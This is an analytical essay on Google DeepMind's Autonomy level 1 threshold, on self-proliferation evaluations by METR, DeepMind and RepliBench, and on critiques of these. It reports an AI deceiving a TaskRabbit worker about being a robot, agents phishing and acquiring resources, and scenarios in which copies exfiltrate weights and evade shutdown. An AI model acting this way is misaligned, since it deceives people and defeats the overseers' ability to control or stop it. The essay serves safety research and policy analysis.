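# Google DeepMind's Autonomy Critical Capability Level and Its Removal from the Frontier Safety Framework

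## Capability thresholds and the worry about self-copying AI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a set of rules that Google's AI research laboratory wrote for itself to catch severe risks from its most capable AI models before they do damage. The first version, published on 17 May 2024, named seven capability thresholds that would call for extra precautions. One of them, Autonomy level 1, covered a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run further copies of itself. On 4 February 2025, DeepMind published version 2.0 without that threshold and explained the removal in a footnote. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), published the same day, highlighted a different change, the addition of measures against models that might one day trick people into giving up control.

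In a typical frontier safety framework, an AI developer identifies a few ways a model could do severe harm, states in advance what a model would have to be able to do before each became a real danger, promises to test for those abilities, and commits to a response if a test finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily promised to publish such a framework. By that August, three detailed examples existed, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

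### How DeepMind sets a threshold

DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of capability at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), DeepMind's researchers set a CCL by tracing the ways a model could cause severe harm in a domain they consider dangerous, such as biology or cyberattack. They then identify the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in that harm, and use it as the CCL.

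Biology illustrates the method. According to DeepMind, many known biological agents are out of reach for non-experts because they don't know enough about which agents could do harm or how to obtain and use them. A model could supply that missing knowledge by providing attack strategies or detailed instructions. One of the CCLs for biology is therefore the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. A model could reach this level without inventing a new pathogen or having any aims of its own.

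If a developer can show that a model falls short of the minimum capability needed for a given path to harm, it has grounds for calling the model safe along that path, whatever else the model can do. But each CCL depends on an account of how the harm would happen. A developer that comes to doubt this account, or decides that another threshold would give earlier warning of the same harm, no longer has a reason to keep the CCL, even if models are getting steadily closer to it.

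DeepMind planned to check how close a model is to the CCL with "early warning evaluations," which a model should pass some time before it reaches that level. In version 1.0, the company aimed to repeat them after every three months of fine-tuning and each time a model's "effective compute" grew sixfold. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms. A model's capability, as DeepMind counted it, included whatever foreseeable fine-tuning or added software could bring out. When a model passes the tests, the company draws up a response plan. The plan can include security mitigations, which guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and deployment mitigations, such as filtering and monitoring, which limit what users can get the model to do. Google DeepMind said that if these were not ready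 in time, it would pause development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

### What autonomous replication involves

Autonomous replication means that an AI system obtains resources and uses them to run more copies of itself without human help. DeepMind's researchers call this self-proliferation. METR's paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses the broader term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes the ability to adapt to new challenges in the wild.

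A language model is easy to copy because it is a large file together with the software that runs it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. It would be new for a system to find the machines, pay for them and keep its copies running without human help.

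That takes several abilities, and discussions of the subject often run them together. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, in *RepliBench*, separated four of them and wrote tests for each:

- **Getting hold of its own weights.** In one test the model has to move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- **Obtaining money or computing power.** The model might have to open a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks along the way, or forge a selfie and an identity card well enough to fool a simple identity check.
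- **Starting a copy.** The model has to set up working copies on a network of machines, and the researchers then see whether a copy can do the same in its turn.
- **Keeping the copy running.** The copy has to hold on to its machine and stay out of human control for long periods. One task is to build a system for directing a whole network of computers.

A system can have only some of these abilities, and it may not need them all. If a developer has published a model's weights, the model does not have to steal them. Some agents are small programs that send queries to a model on the developer's servers and pay by use, so they can multiply by copying the program without access to the weights. The developer could presumably stop such copies by closing the account, which is one reason the more frightening scenarios usually begin with weights outside the developer's control. An experiment in which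 a model starts a copy of itself on a server the experimenters provided does not test whether the model could have paid for the server. The UK AI Security Institute treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably cannot replicate, but it does not treat success on all of them as proof that it can.

### Why a population of copies would be hard to shut down

A developer can switch off a model that misbehaves in the developer's own data centre. But a few hundred copies might instead be running on rented machines in several countries, with different hosting firms and under different names, each earning enough to pay its own running costs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says that "there is no single off switch" for such a growing and scattered population of agents, which nobody owns.

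A copy that earns more than its machine costs can keep running without outside funding and put the surplus towards another machine. If, for illustration, each copy took a month to fund another, one copy would become about a thousand in ten months (two to the tenth power is 1,024), and a raid that wiped out 99% of the copies would set the population back by less than seven months. The worry depends on the copies continuing to earn more than their rent as more of them compete for the same work. If they earn less, the population dies out even without a raid.

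Barnett argues that nobody can yet verify that a model's weights have been deleted, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips and someone may have taken a copy before surveillance began. For a catastrophically dangerous model that could also replicate, Barnett points to a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. This is the strongest form of the worry, and Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises it in arguing that governments should keep the power to restrain AI development.

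Barnett grants that some self-copying systems might spread widely yet still be far from able to do large-scale harm. The UK AI Security Institute similarly describes a range of possible harms, from something like a malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Replication multiplies whatever else a model can do, so the harm from a large number of copies would depend on the model's other abilities, such as how well it can hack.

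### Misuse and misalignment

The kind of risk also depends on who starts the copying. The framework defines misuse risk as the risk that people use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. A criminal releasing a self-copying agent as an improved computer worm would be an example. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, as when an agent decides on its own to copy itself to outside servers so that nobody can shut it down. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out DeepMind's research strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by the adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. They acknowledge that real cases can mix the two. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights to outside servers.

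The same capability needs different safeguards depending on whether a user misuses the model or the model causes harm without being asked to. A developer can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering, or limiting access to vetted users. These measures do little in the second case, where the developer has to monitor the model and restrict what it can access, much as a firm would with an employee it did not trust.

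Anyone worried about the misuse of self-copying AI has to explain what a criminal would gain from an agent that rents its own servers, when the criminal could rent them. That objection has little force when the worry is misalignment, because a misaligned model may have no human partner to rent servers for it. Version 1.0 of the framework put its autonomy threshold under misuse and left misaligned AI to future versions, so the threshold's official justification rested on what bad actors might do with a model that reached it.

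### Where the idea came from

DeepMind's threshold drew on earlier work. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, to test for the same risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly describes the test. ARC placed the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and paid access to a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust.

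They tested the model on parts of the problem, such as phishing a particular person or installing an open-source language model on a new server. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

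Even so, ARC found the model ineffective at replicating itself. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the released version. It called the risk speculative, and traced the idea of self-replication back to at least the Morris worm, a program that spread between computers in 1988.

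Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whether it is inclined to. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and institutes. The last of the nine dangerous capabilities in its table is self-proliferation. A model with this capability could break out of its local environment and evade monitoring. It could earn money through crowdwork or ransomware and spend it on cloud computing to run a large number of other AI systems. It might also devise ways to exfiltrate its own code and weights.

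Shevlane and colleagues added a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it was misused, misaligned or both. Self-proliferation therefore counted against a model in 2023 whether the assumed problem was misuse or misalignment, whereas DeepMind's autonomy threshold a year later was based on misuse alone. They also observed that a model need not have every ability itself, since users or hired workers can sometimes supply the missing ones, as the TaskRabbit worker did.

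At the end of the year, METR published a paper in which Kinniment and colleagues argued that measuring and forecasting the capability could help developers decide how much security and monitoring they need. Paul Christiano of ARC co-wrote both papers. Anthropic and OpenAI had autonomy thresholds before Google did, in policies first published in September and December 2023, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

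Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper, later helped write DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Allan Dafoe, the paper's last-named author, was among those who led the effort. By the time Dragan and colleagues announced the framework, DeepMind's safety team had already built a set of tests with particular emphasis on autonomous agents and had tried them on the company's own models.

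## DeepMind's 2024 tests of self-proliferation

The framework built on tests that DeepMind researchers had published two months earlier, in March 2024. The tests covered self-proliferation and other abilities such as hacking and persuasion. The paper describing them, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, put into practice the 2023 proposal that developers should test for dangerous abilities. Toby Shevlane was the first author of that proposal and the last author of the paper.

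DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then Google's strongest models. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on this family of models, that agents running on them were not close to succeeding on most of the difficult tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving themselves. Google cited Kinniment and colleagues for this kind of test. Their account of METR's earlier tests describes in detail how such an agent works and how it goes wrong.

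### METR's agents and how they failed

METR's scaffolding (the software that turns a model's text into actions) sent the model a goal and a list of available actions, as the program that ARC built around GPT-4 had done. It ran each command the model chose, added the result to the text so far and sent everything back for the next step. This went on until the model returned an answer or got hopelessly stuck.

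METR built four agents this way, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. Harder tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing GPT-J, an open-source language model, on a rented Amazon server. The hardest included stealing a student's Harvard login with a phishing email. The student had agreed to take part, and METR's staff intercepted the emails.

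METR wanted to know what the agents could do, regardless of whether they were willing to do it. When a model refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue. In one phishing run, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on the four simplest tasks. None completed the Bitcoin wallet task, though one created a wallet and then searched repeatedly for its credentials without finding them. The agents often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't recover when something unexpected happened. They repeated commands that had already failed, invented results or misidentified the cause of an error. In the most advanced phishing attempt, the agent researched a different person with the target's name, made an unconvincing copy of the login page, and finally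 clicked the wrong button on a web host's sign-up form.

Some of the failures involved the agents' grasp of their own situation, which matters more for replication than for most work. METR asked the Claude agent to make sure its scaffolding would restart after a crash. While testing its solution, the agent issued a command that would have shut the agent down if its real scaffolding had been running on that machine. Similarly, Google found in a separate test that the Gemini 1.0 models generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the infrastructure around them unless they had hints.

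### DeepMind's tasks and milestones

At least two of DeepMind's ten challenges closely resembled METR's. One was installing a Bitcoin wallet, and the other was setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, compared the steps that different developers' tests covered. By their account, DeepMind's tests required an agent to log in to Google's cloud service and start a machine there. The agent also had to install Mistral-7B, a small open model, and run it as a service. It had to do the same with natbot, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a web browser.

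A test on which every model scores zero gives no warning, because the score would stay at zero while models improved and then jump. Phuong and colleagues therefore divided the challenges into 45 milestones and tested models on individual milestones as well as on whole challenges. Shah and colleagues later cited these milestones as an example of how to capture gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

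The second measure of nearness was the amount of help a model needed. An expert stepped in where the model would otherwise have failed, and the researchers counted the information the expert had to supply, in bits. The less likely the model was to take the right action on its own, the more bits it needed. One bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a model installing a wallet is equally likely to try any of four commands, only one of which works. An expert who points to the right one supplies two bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If the right command is one of 1,024, pointing to it takes ten bits.

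This measure can register progress that milestones miss. If a model still failed a milestone but came much closer to the right command, the number of bits would fall while the milestone count stayed the same. The measure also depends on the expert, whose help might be inefficient and use more bits than the task needs.

### Scores of three Google models

Google repeated the tests on later models in 2024. *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team's report on a family of open-weight models, compares the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, with two Gemini models.

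| Model | Challenges passed from start to finish | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all tasks (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 |

No model finished any challenge. Gemma 2 failed even the easiest, which was again the Bitcoin wallet. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two challenges without completing either from start to finish. Small chances of error add up over a long task. If a challenge had five milestones and a model had an 80% chance of passing each, independently of the others, it would pass all five in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

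The same weakness appeared in the hacking tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 of 76 puzzles in the easier set and none of the 13 challenges based on Hack the Box, a training site for hackers. Google had said that the Gemini 1.0 models could solve entry-level hacking problems but struggled with longer exploration and planning. According to Pan and colleagues, DeepMind and OpenAI attributed their models' failures on replication tasks to similar limits in creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence.

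Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but needed only 15% less help. A plausible explanation is that it passed the easier milestones first. It passed nine more milestones and needed 1,980 fewer bits of help, or 220 per milestone, while the 11,046 bits it still needed come to about 550 for each of the 20 milestones it failed. This calculation is rough, since a model might also need help with a milestone it sometimes passes. But it suggests that extending the milestone scores in a straight line would have predicted full success too early.

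On the other hand, the missing help was not large by human standards. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed an average of about 1,100 bits of help per challenge, which is roughly 140 characters of ordinary stored text, about the length of one long command. The expert's actual advice may have been longer, because predictable text carries less information per character, but a competent programmer could still supply it. A model that scores zero on its own could therefore be of some use to a person who wanted to set up copies of it, even though it would be a failure in the test, which measured unaided replication.

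Gemma 2's score deserves more caution than the other two because anyone can fine-tune the public weights or build better scaffolding, and its report describes the release as irreversible. The Gemma Team tested its instruction-tuned versions, and the report mentions no extra training for the replication tasks. METR had already seen the released version of GPT-4 complete a few more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it further only to be more helpful and harmless. The Gemma Team expected the release to have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. This was its main argument for the release, and it did not depend on these scores.

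### No pass mark for the autonomy threshold

None of these scores was reported as a test of whether a model had reached Autonomy level 1. Phuong and colleagues published their tests before the threshold existed. The *Gemma 2* report came later but gives its scores without mentioning the threshold. No published Google result expressly against Autonomy level 1 has been found. The framework no longer included autonomy as a domain by July 2025, when Google reported a model's results against the framework's thresholds in *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

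Readers couldn't work out the result from the scores either. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that its early warning evaluations would have a specific pass condition, but it did not publish one for autonomy. Nobody outside the company could say whether the condition was one completed challenge, 40 milestones or some amount of expert help. *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, a 2024 commentary, criticized this at the time. It noted that DeepMind had a separate paper on how it would run the tests, but reported seeing no explanation of how the company would tell that a model was about to reach a threshold.

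The gap is easier to excuse in May 2024 than later, because DeepMind called the framework exploratory and did not plan to have it fully in place until early 2025. The models of the day also passed none of the ten challenges, which left little doubt about how to judge them. A model that passed three or four would have been harder to judge.

In version 1.0, DeepMind planned to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. Kinniment and colleagues had warned that their results gave no good assurance about a next generation of models with a hundred times the effective compute, unless developers also tested during training. On DeepMind's schedule, it would test twice before a hundredfold increase and a third time soon after. The commentary called even this too sparse and noted that Anthropic had chosen a fourfold interval and OpenAI a twofold one.

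Phuong and colleagues also included predictions of future capabilities by a team of expert forecasters. Dragan and colleagues mentioned the forecasts when they announced the framework, as part of what might become an early warning system, but gave no dates. The framework itself contains only a loose expectation that early 2025 would be "well before these risks materialize". In March 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 AI systems built on open models had copied themselves to another machine. Some systems could therefore complete the copying part of the problem at about the time DeepMind had meant to have its framework running. The expectation may still have been right, because the experimenters supplied the machine and the login details, and nobody was trying to stop the copies.

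### From separate tasks to surviving copies

Pan and colleagues object that installing Mistral-7B is not self-replication. Their own test required the copy to have the same functions as the original, so that it could in principle make another copy. They say that an open model or a browser agent installed on its own could not do this. They are right that DeepMind's tests did not establish that a model could replicate itself. Mistral-7B is also much smaller than Gemini Ultra, so it is easier to run.

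Using a stand-in was reasonable, though, because giving an experimental agent the weights of Google's best model and a way to send them elsewhere would create some of the danger that the test is meant to detect. Much of the work is also the same whichever model the agent installs, since it has to start a server, add the right software and get the model to answer requests. METR left the theft of weights out of its definition of autonomous replication so that the definition would still be useful if somebody else had leaked or stolen them. Installing a substitute is a fair test of that narrower skill, but it doesn't test whether the model could get hold of its own weights.

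A larger omission was that the tests did not measure whether an agent could earn money. Installing a Bitcoin wallet gives an agent somewhere to keep earnings but does not produce any. The nearest evidence in the *Gemma 2* report comes from a persuasion test called "Money talks", in which people with a £20 bonus talked to a model that tried to get them to give some of it to charity. They did not give a significantly larger share than people whom the researchers asked without a conversation. A copy that has to pay rent every month would need a more dependable income than this, and would have to find customers or victims outside a study.

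No one tried to stop the agents, either. METR mostly gave its agents working accounts, because they often failed to open their own and would otherwise have got no further. In the phishing run, an ordinary security check on a web host's sign-up form stopped the agent. Copies outside human control would constantly face such checks and people trying to shut them down, but a task that ends once a model answers its first request on a new server includes neither.

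METR chose its 12 tasks to be easier than replication in the real world. Its researchers were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate would solve most or all of them, so failure was good evidence that the agents were far from being able to replicate. A high score would have been much harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues describe this as a general problem with testing for dangerous capabilities, because thresholds are often abstract and a full test may be unethical or too expensive. For self-proliferation, a full test would mean releasing an agent onto the internet and seeing whether anyone could get rid of it.

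Failures on these tests are weaker evidence if the testers made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which other researchers improved a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times by letting it use tools and reason in writing. They say it is still an open question how much effort is enough. Pan and colleagues suspect that DeepMind and OpenAI did too little, and complain that neither published enough about its scaffolding, the software around the model, for outsiders to check. Their own results can't show whether they are right, because they used a different task and mostly newer models, and their scaffolding prompted the model to plan three steps ahead. But their complaint about disclosure is fair, because without the original scaffolding, an outsider who got a different score could not tell whether the model or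 the scaffolding caused the difference.

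## The Autonomy level of May 2024

Version 1.0 of the framework covered four domains, and Autonomy was the only one with a single threshold. Google DeepMind set Autonomy level 1 at a model capable of "expanding its effective capacity in the world" by obtaining resources without help and using them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". DeepMind gave no examples of a model that would or would not qualify, so readers have to infer the definition's limits from its wording.

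### What each phrase covers

The phrase about effective capacity means that copying must increase how much the model can do. A model that adds a second working copy can do roughly twice as much at once, so its capacity has grown. Moving to another server and deleting the original would not increase its capacity, even if the move was an escape. Nor would storing a thousand unused copies on a disk. A model could also get more done by hiring people or paying for access to a better model, but the definition covers only growth through additional copies. It doesn't specify how many copies the model must be able to run or how quickly it must add them. Two extra copies would satisfy a literal reading, though they would pose little danger. DeepMind presumably had in mind a process that could continue.

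"Autonomously acquiring resources" would mostly mean getting money or computing power. Pay for freelance work would count, and the proceeds of fraud apparently would too, since the wording doesn't limit the model to lawful means. A budget from an experimenter would not count. A harder case is an agent whose owner gives it $1,000 and tells it to make more by trading shares. The agent earns most of the money itself, but a person provided the starting money and chose the method.

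OpenAI's policy was more explicit about this. In the extracts that METR set side by side in November 2024, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's highest autonomy level is to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". OpenAI added that "minimal" instruction could not include a list of explicit approaches for the model. The trading agent would fail that condition, but it is unclear whether it would meet DeepMind's requirement of acting "autonomously".

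To "run" a copy, the model has to load the weights on a machine with working software and get answers from it. Copying the files is not enough, and copying them to a machine that somebody has already supplied achieves even less, because the model neither found the machine nor paid for it. To "sustain" a copy, the model has to keep it running, though DeepMind did not specify for how long. If a copy runs on a cloud company's free trial and disappears when the trial ends, the model has not sustained it.

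The agent must also make copies "of itself". An agent that installs a smaller model, as in DeepMind's own tests two months earlier, does not meet this condition. It is less clear whether an agent would meet it by copying only its own program and still querying a model on the developer's servers. More agents would be working, but the model itself would not be running on rented hardware.

The requirement that the hardware be rented is the narrowest part of the definition. On a strict reading, an AI worm that spreads through hacked computers stays below Autonomy level 1 however far it spreads, because it rents no hardware. So does a model that starts unauthorised copies of itself inside Google's own data centres. DeepMind can hardly have thought either case harmless, and it had separate thresholds for hacking. Still, anyone who compares a later experiment with the 2024 definition has to decide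 whether to apply the wording strictly or to consider the danger it was meant to address.

DeepMind did not mention a model stealing its own weights, whereas a model that could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security" would reach OpenAI's highest level even if it never ran a copy of itself. It makes more sense to read Autonomy level 1, like METR's definition, as assuming that the model already has access to its weights than as requiring it to steal them. One could argue that theft is implied, because a model can't run copies of itself without its weights, however good it is at renting servers. But then a model could drop below the level because Google had improved its security, and a CCL is supposed to describe the model.

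### What a copy would have to earn

"Sustain" is probably the most demanding word in the definition. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy needs eight H100s, Nvidia chips that companies use to run large models. In mid-October 2026, the going rate for one H100 was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Eight would cost about $526 a day. If the copy earns $650 a day, it saves $124 a day. If a new copy requires a week's rent in advance, or about $3,680, the first copy can pay for it after 30 days. If every copy earns as much as the first, the population doubles every month.

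The time needed to fund a new copy is the start-up cost divided by the difference between daily earnings and daily rent. When that difference is small, a modest change in earnings greatly changes the time needed. If earnings fall by a tenth, to $585, it rises from 30 days to 62. If they fall by a fifth, to $520, the copy loses $6 a day and growth stops.

Rent matters as much as earnings. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour. At that price, the same copy would pay $678 a day and lose $28. A customer with no business history would probably pay closer to the advertised price than to the price in completed deals. Rents can also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For eight chips, that increase adds $125 a day, about the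 whole surplus in the example. Every type of chip had sold out for rental without a long contract, so even a copy with enough money might not have found a machine.

Eight chips is itself a guess. Eight standard H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for a model of around a terabyte unless it is compressed. Sixteen would cost over $1,000 a day. A small model might fit on one chip for $66 a day but would presumably earn less. Whether a model could cover these costs depends on how much it can earn per chip, which none of DeepMind's 2024 tests measured.

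### The danger DeepMind had in mind

DeepMind reasoned that a model at this level would be adaptable, so someone misusing it could cause harm in many ways, making the risks large and hard to predict. Because the model could act on its own and expand its capacity, its activity could also grow "without being hindered by resource constraints". DeepMind added that this activity might be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped bad actors misused or supported the model.

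The claim about resource constraints is overstated. A model that funds itself doesn't need a backer, but it still needs customers or victims and has to pay the market price for chips. The claim about adaptability doesn't quite match the definition. A model that had found one profitable trick, such as a particular kind of advertising fraud, could meet the definition by renting servers and running copies of itself, even if it was good at nothing else and so lacked the adaptability that was supposed to make it dangerous.

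DeepMind also named no particular harm in its rationale. For cyberattacks, it explained that attackers are held back today by the cost of carrying out simple attacks on many targets and the expertise needed for severe ones, and it described how a model could remove those obstacles. For autonomy, it described a general power to do more of whatever the model was doing. This fits awkwardly with DeepMind's own method, which started from the main paths to harm. A defender could reply that a general-purpose capability is worrying precisely because it has no main path. That seems to me a fair reason to worry, but the threshold still lacked a concrete scenario that anyone could check.

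DeepMind treated autonomy as a misuse risk. It defined the domain as "risks of the misuse of AI models" that can act flexibly over long periods, and a footnote also classifies autonomy as potential misuse. Dragan and colleagues wrote in the announcement that the main aim for autonomy, as for biology and cyberattack, was to assess what "threat actors" could do with a model. DeepMind mentioned misaligned AI only in a list of future work, where it said that systems "acting adversarially against humans" might require new tests and new control measures.

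*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* objected that DeepMind had made autonomy a category but presumed that the models themselves posed no such threat. Its author agreed that they probably would not pose one for a while, but was less sure than DeepMind seemed to be. The author wanted the company to start checking for misalignment immediately, or at least to explain how the autonomy tests would cover it.

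In an online discussion of the framework, a DeepMind employee said the company had started with deliberate misuse because those risks "seemed more likely to us to appear first". This is a sensible reason for the order of work in biology and hacking, where some people already want to do harm but lack the skill. It is less convincing for self-copying, where much of the worry is about a model copying itself without being told to.

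In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, DeepMind safety researchers Shah and Farquhar (2026) still describe misalignment as distinct from autonomy, with some overlap. The distinction is reasonable, since a model with bad aims may be unable to rent a server, and an agent that can copy itself may be following a criminal's instructions. Version 1.0 did not cover the overlap, in which a model copies itself to pursue its own aims.

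### The other six levels

DeepMind set two thresholds in each of the other three domains.

| Domain | Threshold | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert develop new biological threats that could cause a very severe incident |
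| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Greatly speed up AI research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
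| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Each biology and cyber threshold describes a model carrying out an attack or helping someone with one. By contrast, a model could reach autonomy level 1 or either of the two research thresholds, which DeepMind reworded in version 2.0, without hurting anybody. DeepMind acknowledged this for the first research level, writing that faster AI research would make harm more likely if models by then had capabilities like those in the other CCLs. The harm from self-copying also depends on a model's other capabilities, but DeepMind did not say so in its rationale for the autonomy level.

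Several readers thought the thresholds were very high. Within days of the release, Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, judged that six of the seven capabilities would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, and about four would be a big deal for humanity's survival. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* called Autonomy level 1 "a five alarm fire" and equated it with OpenAI's critical level. Another reader was worried because the label "level 1" seemed to imply that DeepMind would add few new safeguards before a model reached that level.

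More importantly, Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody can call a threshold too high without knowing which safeguards go with it. A high threshold can be safe if tests show early that a model is approaching it and the developer then does enough. The safety of Autonomy level 1 therefore depended on the tests and the developer's response.

### Tests with a safety buffer

DeepMind planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Under this schedule, a model could cross a CCL between two tests. To address this risk, DeepMind planned to use tests that were easier than the CCL. It would choose ones it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL.

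Suppose a model would reach Autonomy level 1 at 30 units of effective compute, and DeepMind tests it at 1, 6 and 36 units. If the test were as hard as the threshold, the model would first pass at 36 units, after it had already reached the level. With the buffer, the model should be able to pass from 5 units onwards. DeepMind would get its warning at 6 units, and the model's effective compute could still grow fivefold before it reached the level.

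The buffer doesn't always give this much warning. If the level were at 37 units, a model at 6 units would be slightly more than a factor of six away and might still fail the test. The warning would then come at 36 units, when an increase of less than 3% would take the model to the level. If the tests work as intended, the rule ensures a warning before a model reaches the level, but the warning may come too late to prepare. DeepMind could have gained more time by making the tests even easier to pass, but this would have caused more false alarms.

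It is also hard to know how easy such a test should be. Nobody had seen a model at Autonomy level 1, so there was no way to check whether a model that passed half the milestones in DeepMind's 2024 tests was a factor of six in compute away from that level or a factor of sixty. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* pointed out that wide gaps between tests rely on capabilities rising smoothly with compute. Replication may not improve that smoothly, because a small gain in reliability at each of its many steps can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

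Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, was encouraged that DeepMind was working on more scientific methods but thought the framework document gave little detail about how DeepMind would run the tests. Albergotti concluded that nobody really knew whether the technology existed for the framework to succeed.

Stein-Perlman also noted that DeepMind had not mentioned testing a model again after release, when people find better prompts and build better software around it. DeepMind replied that the omission was due to poor wording and that the three-month rule was meant to cover such improvements too. This clarification was useful for autonomy because much of an agent's ability to work through a long task comes from the software around the model.

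### Two scales of safeguards

If a model passed the tests, DeepMind would choose safeguards from two scales. The security scale had five levels, and DeepMind compared the upper four with a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's scale ranks protection for model weights from 1 to 5 by the strength of the attacker it should withstand.

| Security level | Main measures | Nearest RAND level |
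|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Ordinary industry controls, such as multi-factor authentication | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models, and records of each model's origin that nobody can forge | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can get at the weights alone, except where the business needs it | 3 to 4 |
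| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers reach the weights only through tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, even in groups, and special hardware protects them during use | 5 |

The deployment scale ran from 0 to 3. Level 0 was the safety training and general filters that models already had. At level 1, DeepMind would add safeguards against misuse of the specific capability, and a red team (testers who act as attackers) would periodically try to get around them.

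Level 2 required a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. DeepMind would use it to set a limit on the number of incidents, and would release the model only after a red team had shown that the safeguards met this limit. Level 2 also included some monitoring of large-scale use inside the company. Level 3 meant high confidence that nobody could access the capability, and DeepMind said that how to achieve this technically was still an open research problem.

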